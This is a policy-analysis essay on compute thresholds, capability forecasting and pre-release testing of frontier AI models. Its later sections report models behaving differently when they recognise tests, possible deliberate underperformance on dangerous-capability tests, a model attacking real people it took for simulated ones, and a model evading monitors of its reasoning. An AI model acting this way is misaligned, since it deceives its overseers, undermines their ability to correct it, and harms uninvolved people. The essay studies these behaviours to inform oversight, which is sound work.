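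Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of capability by combining 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. To isolate the effect of compute, they looked at three families of Meta's Llama models, in which the models share algorithms and data within each family and differ mainly in scale. Capability rose with the logarithm of compute, by an average of about 0.39 points for each tenfold increase.

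Capability depends on algorithms and data as well as compute. The best models improved by about 0.55 points a year, and Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms and data would have added about 0.3 points a year with no increase in compute. Compute easily separates models that are thousands of times apart in scale, but between two models near the same threshold, a year's difference in methods can matter more than the difference in FLOP.

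Some models clearly score higher than others trained with more compute. GPT-4.5 scored 2.09 on this scale, and Epoch AI estimates that its training took 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about six times the EU threshold. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 2.47, although Epoch AI thinks its training probably took less than 10^25 FLOP, which would put it below the threshold. The gap between their scores is roughly what a tenfold increase in compute would normally bring.

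### Algorithmic progress

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how quickly it reduces the training compute needed for a given level of performance. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), based on 230 models, was long the source of the standard estimate, a threefold reduction each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses a 2024 study for its range of two- to sixfold.

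Newer estimates vary far more. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds a fall of only 1.6-fold a year with data and model size held constant. Ho and colleagues estimate sixfold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 essay by Anson Ho, gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which gives the highest estimate, measures how quickly later models match a level that an earlier model has reached.

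| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6-fold | 4.9 years |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3-fold | 2.1 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 1.3 years |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 10-fold | 1 year |
| MIRI | 60-fold | 7 months |

Once the training compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold, a model below the EU threshold can match an earlier one at California's. Estimates of how long that takes range from seven months to five years, so a legislature can't write a reliable schedule in advance for lowering a threshold.

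The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Gundlach leaves out better data, which the Epoch AI essay suggests is behind much of the progress. But even within Ho and colleagues' study, estimates from the three Llama families range from no fall to a fiftyfold one. Researchers have to estimate how much of the improvement in models came from extra compute before attributing the rest to algorithms and data, and Ho and colleagues had only 12 models to estimate the effect of compute from.

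A single yearly rate may also be the wrong way to describe progress, because the gain from an innovation can depend on scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models of older and newer designs and removed individual innovations to measure how much compute each saved. Most saved less than half the compute, and together they accounted for less than a tenfold gain. The big exception was the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over the older LSTM design grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a higher one.

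Gundlach and colleagues estimate that most of the gains up to 2023 came from the Transformer and from a better balance between model size and data, both of which save more compute at larger scales. The estimate relies on a long extrapolation, from experiments of at most about 10^18 FLOP to about 10^23 FLOP.

If they are right, effective compute is a less reliable unit than company policies assumed. Suppose a new model uses 1.2 times the raw compute of the last one tested, plus a new method that cuts the compute needed threefold in small experiments but tenfold at full scale. Its effective compute has grown 3.6-fold using the small-scale figure and 12-fold using the full-scale one. Under a rule that requires a check at every fourfold increase, the first result requires no check, while the second means one is well overdue. Gundlach and colleagues also show that progress can look exponential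 compared with one reference model and non-existent compared with another. A policy that uses such intervals has to name the reference model and the scale in advance, or the developer can choose whichever gives the more convenient answer.

### Reasoning, inference and distillation

Until recently, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, so Heim and Koessler advised regulators in 2024 to count only pretraining. That advice soon became outdated because, around September 2024, developers began using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train models to reason at length before answering. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), a reasoning model can match an ordinary one with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its illustration, spending $20 million on pretraining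 and $2 million on the new post-training achieves the same performance as spending $200 million and $2 million under the old methods.

Epoch AI concludes that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, its immediate predecessor. Earlier generations of GPT had each used about 100 times as much as the one before. The news outlet Transformer calculates in *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP for pretraining to continue that trend. If the estimate of 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4.5 is about right, GPT-5 probably fell below 10^26 FLOP. A rule that applied only to models that individually passed 10^26 FLOP would then not have covered GPT-5, although it was the state of the art when OpenAI released it in August 2025.

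This gap may be temporary. Epoch AI explains GPT-5 by competitive pressure and by techniques that OpenAI could not yet apply at the largest scale. It expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5. Once post-training makes up a large share of total compute, further growth in post-training will noticeably raise the FLOP count, provided that the law counts it.

Inference compute is harder to bring within a threshold. Users can get better answers from a finished model by letting it reason for longer or by sampling many answers and picking the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) illustrates this with a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it can use a lot of inference. The legal thresholds don't count inference, though the EU Code of Practice lets developers use it as a trigger for light tests.

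Inference also gets cheaper after a model's release. Epoch AI finds that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Better hardware explains part of this. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses an estimate that excludes hardware improvements, in which the inference compute needed for a given score on hard science questions falls about 3.2-fold a year. That estimate comes from a small set of open models over a short period.

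The growth of inference could also complicate outside verification. Inspectors can currently tell training from inference by the pattern of computation on the chips, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that this may become harder as the two converge.

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Epoch AI reports that DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute. At that ratio, the student of a 10^26-FLOP teacher would take 3 × 10^24 FLOP and fall below the EU threshold. A recital in the AI Act suggests counting the compute used to generate synthetic training data. But generating the data takes far less compute than training the teacher, and nobody has settled whether the teacher's own training should count.

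Distillation reproduces a teacher model's abilities with less compute but doesn't take them beyond the teacher's level, so a new danger should appear first in a large model. It then spreads quickly. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* predicts that any frontier ability will be widely available in less than a year, through open models that run on a personal computer.

### Effects on thresholds and intervals

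| Change | Fixed threshold in raw FLOP | Interval in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms and data | Equally capable models fall below it | Includes the gain, if the developer estimates it correctly |
| Reinforcement learning after pretraining | Includes the extra compute at most, not the much larger gain | Includes the gain only if measured after post-training |
| More inference compute | Includes none of it | Includes the gain only if tests allow as much inference as users will |
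| Distillation | Leaves out the student and usually the teacher's compute | Requires no check if the student performs no better than a model already tested |

GPT-5 scored 2.65 on Ho and colleagues' scale, 0.56 points above GPT-4.5. Using their average figure for the effect of compute, a gain of that size would have taken about 28 times the compute with unchanged methods. Effective compute therefore rose about 28-fold from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, enough for two checks under a fourfold rule, even though raw compute fell. The size of the rise is very uncertain. Estimates range from about 16-fold to more than 100-fold, depending on which Llama family sets the conversion rate, but all of them would have triggered a check.

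An interval in effective compute therefore accommodates the changes since 2024 much better than a fixed threshold does. But developers can't measure effective compute before training, and outsiders can't easily check it afterwards, so Heim and Koessler recommended it for companies' internal use and advised against using it in regulation.

### How many models the thresholds cover

Some capable models fall below the fixed thresholds, but a growing number of others exceed them. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler could name only a handful of models above 10^25 FLOP. A year later, Epoch AI listed 33. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that there will be between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028.

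The first model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP was probably Grok-3, in February 2025. Epoch AI projects around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Cheaper chips are part of the reason. Heim and Koessler cite a doubling of compute per dollar every 2.1 years. At that rate, a training run that cost $70 million in 2024 would cost about $19 million in 2028.

The largest known run already used 50 times the compute of the EU threshold, so the threshold no longer covers only the most advanced models. That would be tolerable if covered models required only a notification and a light test. But fully assessing about 200 models would strain regulators and outside evaluators, and many of those models would be well behind the frontier.

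### Hooker's critique and the replies

Sara Hooker raised many of these points in her 2024 critique of compute thresholds. As Ansari summarises it, Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is unstable, that more compute doesn't always bring more risk, and that thresholds ignore how people use and improve a model after training. In his 2025 work on inference scaling, Toby Ord adds that a rapid shift towards using more compute when a model is run would derail governance built on training-compute thresholds.

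Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker overlooked the purpose of thresholds, which is to identify models for closer examination. They also expected the link between compute and capability to weaken gradually, and doubted that post-training would let a model skip generations of scaling. Later events support Hooker on that forecast, since reasoning cut the compute needed tenfold within months.

The reply about filtering is stronger, as long as the threshold is low. Heim and Koessler had suggested setting it about ten times lower to allow for better post-training. A threshold of 10^25 leaves that much room, and most of the leading models of mid-2025 were on Epoch AI's list. The list probably missed o4-mini but included o3, a larger related model, and testing o3 could have given warning of similar abilities. A threshold of 10^26 is a poor filter by itself if it missed GPT-5. Ansari, who wants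 rules for inference, also accepts training compute as a preliminary screen.

Moving the threshold is only a partial solution, because there are good reasons both to lower it and to raise it. Suppose 10^26 FLOP was the right level in October 2023 and regulators wanted to keep covering equally capable models. Three years later, the threshold would need to be 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP if algorithms improved threefold a year, or 10^23 if they improved tenfold. A run of 10^23 FLOP cost about $70,000 at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, so a threshold that low would cover universities and small start-ups.

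Regulators could instead raise the threshold as training runs grow, for instance to a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. With Grok 4 as the largest, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and GPT-5 might well have been below it. Reviewing the threshold regularly is still better than fixing it in statute, but regulators have to consider test results as well as compute.

Rules against evasion can close some of the gaps. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) identifies four ways to build a frontier model below a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using an unusually large amount of inference. A law can address the first three by adding up the training compute from every stage and every reused part, as California's does for fine-tuning. This doesn't address heavy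 inference, which needs no extra training compute, or ordinary progress in algorithms.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating large developers instead of individual models, which is the most convincing answer to whom a rule should cover. A developer's total spending on AI includes experiments, teacher models, reinforcement learning and inference, so moving work from one stage to another wouldn't help it avoid the rule. Most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs, according to media reports cited by Epoch AI.

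Outsiders can also estimate a company's total compute more easily than that of a single model. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure was nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates compute use at five leading developers.

Regulating by developer has two weaknesses. The rule would miss a small company that distils a dangerous model from someone else's. It also wouldn't determine when to test, since a company that spends $40 billion a year is above the threshold every day, so it would still need a trigger tied to the developer's models, such as a release, a date or an interval. Spending is therefore a good replacement for compute for deciding which developers to cover, but not for scheduling checks during a training run.

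### From capability to risk

All of these measurements concern the link between compute and capability. The link between capability and risk is harder to study because there is no record of AI catastrophes to compare with models' compute or scores. Ho and colleagues' benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and a high score on them doesn't establish that a model could help someone make a pathogen. An overall score also hides specialisation. Claude models, for example, do better at coding than their overall scores predict and worse on a test that involves images. A model trained heavily on biology could be dangerous despite an ordinary overall score.

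Koessler and colleagues point out that risk also depends on things outside the model. If a company offers a model through a monitored service and later publishes the weights, the training compute and benchmark scores stay the same, but anyone can then remove the safeguards.

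## Experiments on evaluations: what a test result shows and how long it holds

Because training compute is only a rough guide to danger, most company policies base decisions about safeguards on evaluations. An evaluation measures one version of a model, using the prompts and tools testers have at the time.

### Gains after the test

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) compares the gains from prompting, tools, scaffolding and fine-tuning by estimating how much extra training compute would have improved the model by the same amount. Suppose a model scores 40% on a maths test without a calculator and 55% with one. If the model would need five times the training compute to score 55% without the calculator, the calculator's compute-equivalent gain is five.

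Most of the techniques they surveyed had a gain above five, and many were above 20.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Computation per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on factual, maths and date questions | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times as much |
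| An agent that splits work among copies of the model | Over 10 on a coding benchmark | None | About 80 times as much |
| Generating 100 answers and submitting the one a trained checker rates highest | Over 26 on a maths benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times as much |
| Fine-tuning on examples and human preferences | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language benchmarks | About 0.31% | Unchanged |

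Davidson and colleagues calculated these figures from other researchers' papers and ran no experiments. They have little confidence in any single figure, but think the set gives a fair idea of the typical gain. Many figures are lower bounds, because they come from cases where an improved small model beat a larger one. The model with the calculator and search engine, for example, outscored GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much compute to train. The gains are also often limited to particular tasks. A calculator doesn't help a model plan a cyberattack, so a twentyfold gain in maths doesn't show how much more dangerous the model is.

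In the earlier safety buffer example, an elicitation gain of 20 instead of five would raise the required buffer from 20-fold to 80-fold. That may be too pessimistic for a current model. Developers now build step-by-step reasoning and tool use into their models, so a careful test before release already includes much of the gain that Davidson and colleagues measured. The buffer needs to cover the gain from techniques that nobody has found yet, and nobody knows how large that gain is or how well such gains combine.

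Newer measurements show that large gains still occur. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The model solved about 33% with their simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public scaffold that used it.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had improved within about a month of its launch. *Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that AISI retested the model in May 2026, using a newer checkpoint. In three of ten attempts, it broke through a simulated computer network that no model had previously beaten. Ten attempts are too few to measure the success rate well, but enough to show that the earlier result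 no longer held. AISI also expected scores to rise further if testers let the models process more text per task.

A trigger based on training compute would miss most of these gains. Fine-tuning a model with 1% of its original training compute raises the total by only 1%, far short of a fourfold interval, even if the model improves as much as it would have with five times the training compute. An interval measured in effective compute would count the gain, but only after someone had tested the model and found it.

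The gain may come from someone other than the developer. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of $50 million for the compute used to train GPT-4. Fine-tuning that takes between 0.01% and 1% of that compute would cost between $5,000 and $500,000, which many outsiders can afford. When an outsider publishes a better scaffold, the developer has not trained or released anything, so compute and release triggers don't apply, but a fixed date for retesting still does.

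The retest has to use the best current tools and prompts, because repeating an old test on an unchanged model will mostly reproduce the old score. The evidence supports including a retest date in the policy, but it doesn't show whether retesting every three months is better than every six. AISI estimated that performance on cyber tasks had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, which would mean a 2.4-fold rise in six months. That figure includes new models, so it overstates how fast a single model improves after release.

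### Forecasts from smaller models and early checkpoints

A developer could act sooner if it could predict the finished model's test scores before or during training. Pimpale and colleagues describe one approach, observational scaling laws, which Ruan and colleagues published in 2024. Researchers take the scores of many existing models on many benchmarks and look for a common factor behind them. In Ruan and colleagues' data, one factor explained about 80% of the variation. Within a family of similar models, researchers can then predict this factor from training compute and use it to predict the score on a particular test.

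The second prediction follows an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(ax + b))

Here x is the general level of capability, and a and b are constants fitted to past results. The curve makes low scores hard to interpret, because two low scores in a row may come just before a steep rise. If a checkpoint scores 2% on a test for a dangerous capability, equal steps in general capability on a typical curve could take the score to 13%, then 53%, then 89%.

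Small errors at the bottom of the curve also lead to large errors in the forecast. On a test of 100 questions, a score of 2% means two right answers. If the model had got one right instead, the forecast for two steps later would be 36%, and if it had got four right, 69%. Early testing therefore needs some questions easy enough for a weak model to answer.

More basically, Ruan and colleagues' method can't predict the scores of a new model family until researchers have tested some of its models. A forecast from an older family misses later improvements in algorithms, so a developer that has improved its algorithms since its last model would tend to forecast too low.

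Pimpale and colleagues measured forecasting errors using 38 models and six general benchmarks. They fitted each method to the older models, then predicted the scores of the best newer ones. They either forecast scores directly or first estimated general capability, using the common factor or users' ratings of the models' answers. The table gives the typical error in percentage points, calculated so that large misses count for more.

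| Forecast based on | Direct | Through users' ratings | Through the common factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

Release date gave the best forecast, probably because it reflects better algorithms as well as more compute. But it predicts how good the best models will be at a given time, so it is little help to a developer comparing two possible training runs that would finish in the same month.

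An error of eight points matters near a threshold. Suppose a developer forecasts a score of 50% and sets its alarm at 60%. If the errors follow a bell curve with a typical size of 8.2 points, the model has about a one in nine chance of scoring above 60%. With the best forecast from compute, the chance is about one in six.

Elicitation adds a further error. Pimpale and colleagues forecast that by January 2026 agents would solve 54% of SWE-Bench Verified with a simple scaffold and 87% with the best ones. For Cybench, the hacking benchmark, they forecast 55% and 66%, and they suggest that the gap was smaller because people had put less effort into finding good scaffolds for hacking. A narrow gap on a test of dangerous capabilities may therefore only mean that people have put little effort into finding better scaffolds. They also warn that their forecasts could be too low because they left out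 the recent growth in inference compute.

Even companies with far more data have trouble seeing a change in the trend. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that a lasting change of slope now fitted its index of model capabilities better than the one-time jump it had earlier described (quoted by Mowshowitz in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). The company also told investors that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration in its development until after it happened.

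In the same month, Anthropic's threshold of a doubling in the rate of AI progress was hard to apply. An estimate that Mowshowitz cites put progress at 1.88 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and 32 of 100 refits of the data gave a figure of two or more. An estimate this uncertain can't show whether the model crossed the threshold. Anthropic based its decision that the threshold had been met on what it expected from future models.

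Forecasts are good enough for deciding when to start preparing safeguards and which checkpoints to test, but not for excusing a model from testing. If a forecast overestimates a model's capabilities, the developer builds some security early. But if it underestimates them and the policy allowed the developer to skip the test, nobody discovers the error until later.

Testing a checkpoint partly avoids the problem, because the testers measure a model that already exists. Since fine-tuning usually costs less than 1% as much as training, a developer can also briefly fine-tune a few checkpoints before testing them, so that the results include some of the gains from post-training. But Davidson and colleagues note that many techniques start to work only once a model is large enough, so a scaffold that fails on an early checkpoint may succeed on the finished model.

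Testing an early version can also overstate what the released model can do. METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the version the company released. A developer that tests an early version should therefore check what changed before it applies the result to the version it releases.

### From a test score to real harm

MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025) reports that by December 2025 AISI had found models far ahead of PhD-level experts in some aspects of biology and chemistry. If written tests reliably predicted practical help, a beginner with one of these models should have done much better in a laboratory than a beginner without one.

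Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial to test whether AI models help novices with laboratory work in biology. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI models. The other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Everyone worked alone on five tasks that together represented the work of producing a virus. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

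The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Predicted by specialists and skilled forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Observed | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

The planners and the forecasters both expected AI to more than double the success rate. Among all participants, AI made no significant difference to the main measure or to any single task. The biggest gain was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others. The AI group also got further through the procedures, with a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

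So few people finished that, by Hong and colleagues' calculation, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, they pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore evidence against a very large benefit to beginners from mid-2025 models, but it is compatible with a modest one.

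Users probably account for part of the gap between the written test results and the laboratory results. Specialists write the benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask and may not notice a wrong answer. The models often gave wrong details on one of the harder tasks. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work for the model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Better user training or newer models might have narrowed the gap.

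This makes a high score on a written test a reason for policymakers to look more closely, but weak evidence by itself that a model can help a beginner cause a catastrophe. The trial doesn't show how a policy should treat a low score. Its results with beginners also may not apply to trained biologists, who could spot a model's mistakes and use the correct parts of its answers.

A trial like this takes too long to guide the decision to release a particular model. OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 while participants were still in the laboratory, and Hong and colleagues published their results almost six months after the last session. Developers and governments could instead run such trials regularly, apart from any launch, to learn what a given score on a written test means in practice. They could then use the results to set a better-founded pass mark for the quick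 tests before release.

In Anthropic's November 2026 exercise for Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz quotes, expert teams wrote reports with the model's help, and graders judged them. The graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the previous model, Opus 5.5. But no report scored above three out of ten for feasibility, and the model still misjudged which technical details mattered. The time estimate suggests that the model's help is growing rapidly, even though the feasibility scores suggest that the plans wouldn't work. Mowshowitz agrees that the model fell short of Anthropic's higher biology threshold, but asks what score would have reached it. Unless a company sets that score before the test, it can choose whichever measure supports the release.

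### Behaviour in a test and outside it

Recent models often recognise tests. AISI tested whether two Anthropic models would sabotage safety research, and couldn't rule out that the models behaved differently because they knew they were being evaluated. Anthropic tries to measure such effects by finding the share of test cases where internal signs of test awareness appear to shape the model's choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this share was 43% for Mythos 5.2 and between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how the awareness changed the models' behaviour, or in which direction.

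Models can behave better or worse in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six OpenAI models behaved in a safety test and in similar situations during real use. All six behaved worse in the test, although one might expect models to behave better when they recognise a test. The gap was between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

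Hsu and Arnesen tested whether models respected warnings. They found that telling a model about the test made no significant difference, but that its guess about the test's purpose mattered. Models succeeded in 61.3% of the attempts where they guessed the purpose correctly, compared with only 22.8% where they took the warnings for a trick they were supposed to resist. The test matched real use only approximately, and the sample was small, with six models from one company.

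*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment with another model that suggested the opposite. Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when told that it was being tested. The previous version's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result very tentative, but if both findings hold, developers can't correct for test awareness by adding or subtracting a standard amount.

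Awareness of being tested can distort capability tests as well. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic warns in its 2026 risk report that a model could deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, either because people told it to or for reasons that arose in the model. A low score from a model that can recognise the test is therefore weaker evidence of safety than the same score from an older model that couldn't.

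Testing an earlier checkpoint probably doesn't solve this. OpenAI finds that each generation of models recognises tests more easily, so an early checkpoint may well recognise them less often than the finished model. But it also behaves less like the finished model, since much of post-training is meant to change how a model behaves.

Observing models during real work looks more promising. In Hsu and Arnesen's study, the models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and internal deployment. A period of limited internal use before release would give a developer evidence that no staged test can provide. But the model would already be doing real work when that evidence arrives, so the developer still needs a test and some safeguards before the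 period begins.

A model can still mistake a real setting for a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied a case in which an Anthropic model attempted a cyberattack on real people who had nothing to do with the test it was taking. In reconstructions, the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning treats the situation as a simulation. That is sensible for a trigger too, because a model that attacks people whenever it wrongly takes them for simulations is dangerous.

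Monitoring may also become less reliable as developers come to need it more. AISI's report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) finds that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra evaded monitors of its written reasoning better than its predecessor did in some tests. A developer that plans to rely on observing internal use therefore has to check beforehand that its monitors can catch misbehavior by the new model, and check again whenever the model changes.

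## The record: how developers tested, and what the tests changed

How much testers can find depends partly on how long they have with the model. They need time to design tasks, look for prompts and tools that bring out its abilities, and read through what it did. Before recent launches, outside testers have often had about a week.

### Time for outside testing

miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the testing periods that developers and evaluators have disclosed, many of them in system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models. miclchen did the research with Claude Opus 4.6 and spot-checked the results. The table gives the main entries since late 2024. Apollo Research is a safety lab, and SecureBio runs evaluations of biological risk.

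| Model | Release | Outside tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier checkpoint |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI and Apollo Research | Less than a week |
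| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The European Code of Practice treats 20 business days as suitable for most evaluations. Only GPT-5 comes close, with METR getting its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025, 20 working days before the release on 7 August. The short periods don't show that anyone broke the Code, since most of these releases came before it applied or before the Commission could enforce it, and developers also run their own tests.

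Testers also need to finish early enough for the developer to act on what they find. METR gave its preliminary results on GPT-5 six days before release and finished testing o1-preview three days before launch. A developer could add a filter in that time but could hardly retrain the model without delaying the release.

Apollo Research received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before launch and a second two days later, though it has indicated that it had less testing time than those dates suggest. It gave no formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop. Anthropic released the model without that assessment. Under a policy that requires developers only to give outsiders access, Anthropic would have complied.

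The list has large gaps. It leaves out every model whose testing period nobody disclosed, and it has just one entry for Google DeepMind, whose testers had "a number of weeks" with Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024. Evaluators may be more likely to mention a period when it was too short, which would make the list understate how long testers usually get. Developers that allowed hardly any time may have disclosed nothing, which would have the opposite effect.

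Testing seems to have taken longer before 2025, although the table doesn't show a steady decline. Outside testers had versions of GPT-4o for about two and a half months before its launch in May 2024. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*.

Some of the most in-depth work by outside evaluators now happens apart from model launches. METR still evaluates models before release, including GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September. One of its staff also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents, and another did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research. They found new vulnerabilities at both companies. METR's study of how fast Anthropic's research is accelerating took about 11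 weeks. Evaluators can more easily get that much time when their work is tied to a fixed date or a standing agreement rather than a launch.

### Late, skipped and rewritten steps

When a developer doesn't take a step that outsiders expected, the trigger may have been vague, or the developer may have skipped the step or changed the rule beforehand. Anthropic has published the most about its own lapses, so it is easier to criticise than other developers.

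Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2024) described how the company was applying its first policy, parts of which it had already found ambiguous. An internal team checked whether the tests of Claude 3 Opus had drawn out the model's full ability. Anthropic passed the team's comments to its board and summarised them for the US Commerce Department.

That October, Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) reported the results of the company's first compliance review. Staff had finished one set of evaluations three days late. The policy hadn't made clear how to record changes to its placeholder tests. Some tests had left out standard techniques that might have raised scores slightly, such as asking the model to reason step by step or picking the best of several answers. Anthropic judged that these problems had posed minimal risk at most,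 because it had used the extra days to improve the tests and its models were still far enough from the thresholds.

The three-day delay was trivial, and the company could identify it only because the policy set a date. The weak elicitation may be more serious. On Davidson and colleagues' figures, step-by-step prompting alone can produce a far larger gain than the 1.5-fold gain that Anthropic's buffer allowed for. Anthropic's reassurance therefore depends on its judgement that better elicitation would have made little difference on these particular tests.

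Anthropic concluded that it needed better tracking of compliance and "more flexibility". Better tracking directly addresses lapses in compliance, but flexibility makes them rarer partly by leaving fewer precise requirements to miss.

The company rewrote another promise before having to keep it. In 2023 it had promised to define ASL-4, its next level of safeguards, by the time it had a model that needed ASL-3. It repeated the substance of that promise in May 2024, saying that before it did anything that required the ASL-3 standard, it would publish the standard's limits and a new set of dangerous capabilities to test for. But when it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025, it had not fully defined ASL-4. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated and pointed to the October 2024 revision.

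Anthropic therefore didn't break the rule in force in May 2025. It had a defined process for changes, which required the board's approval, and had set capability thresholds for ASL-4. But the detailed warning tests that the first policy required in advance were gone. Obsolete found that the main version history didn't explicitly mention this change, although a marked-up copy linked from the same page did. Without those tests, outsiders had less basis for judging Anthropic's announcement that it had ruled out the need for ASL-4.

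The largest rewrite came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training if it couldn't make a model safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member explaining that the company no longer wanted to tie itself "to the mast". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz credits the earlier policy with getting ASL-3 safeguards built and prompting rivals to write frameworks. He also thanks Anthropic for announcing the change before it had to break the promise. But he argues that people had relied on the promise, and that withdrawing it will make later agreements between companies and governments harder. His argument seems right, and it applies to other companies' promises too, since most can be revised the same way.

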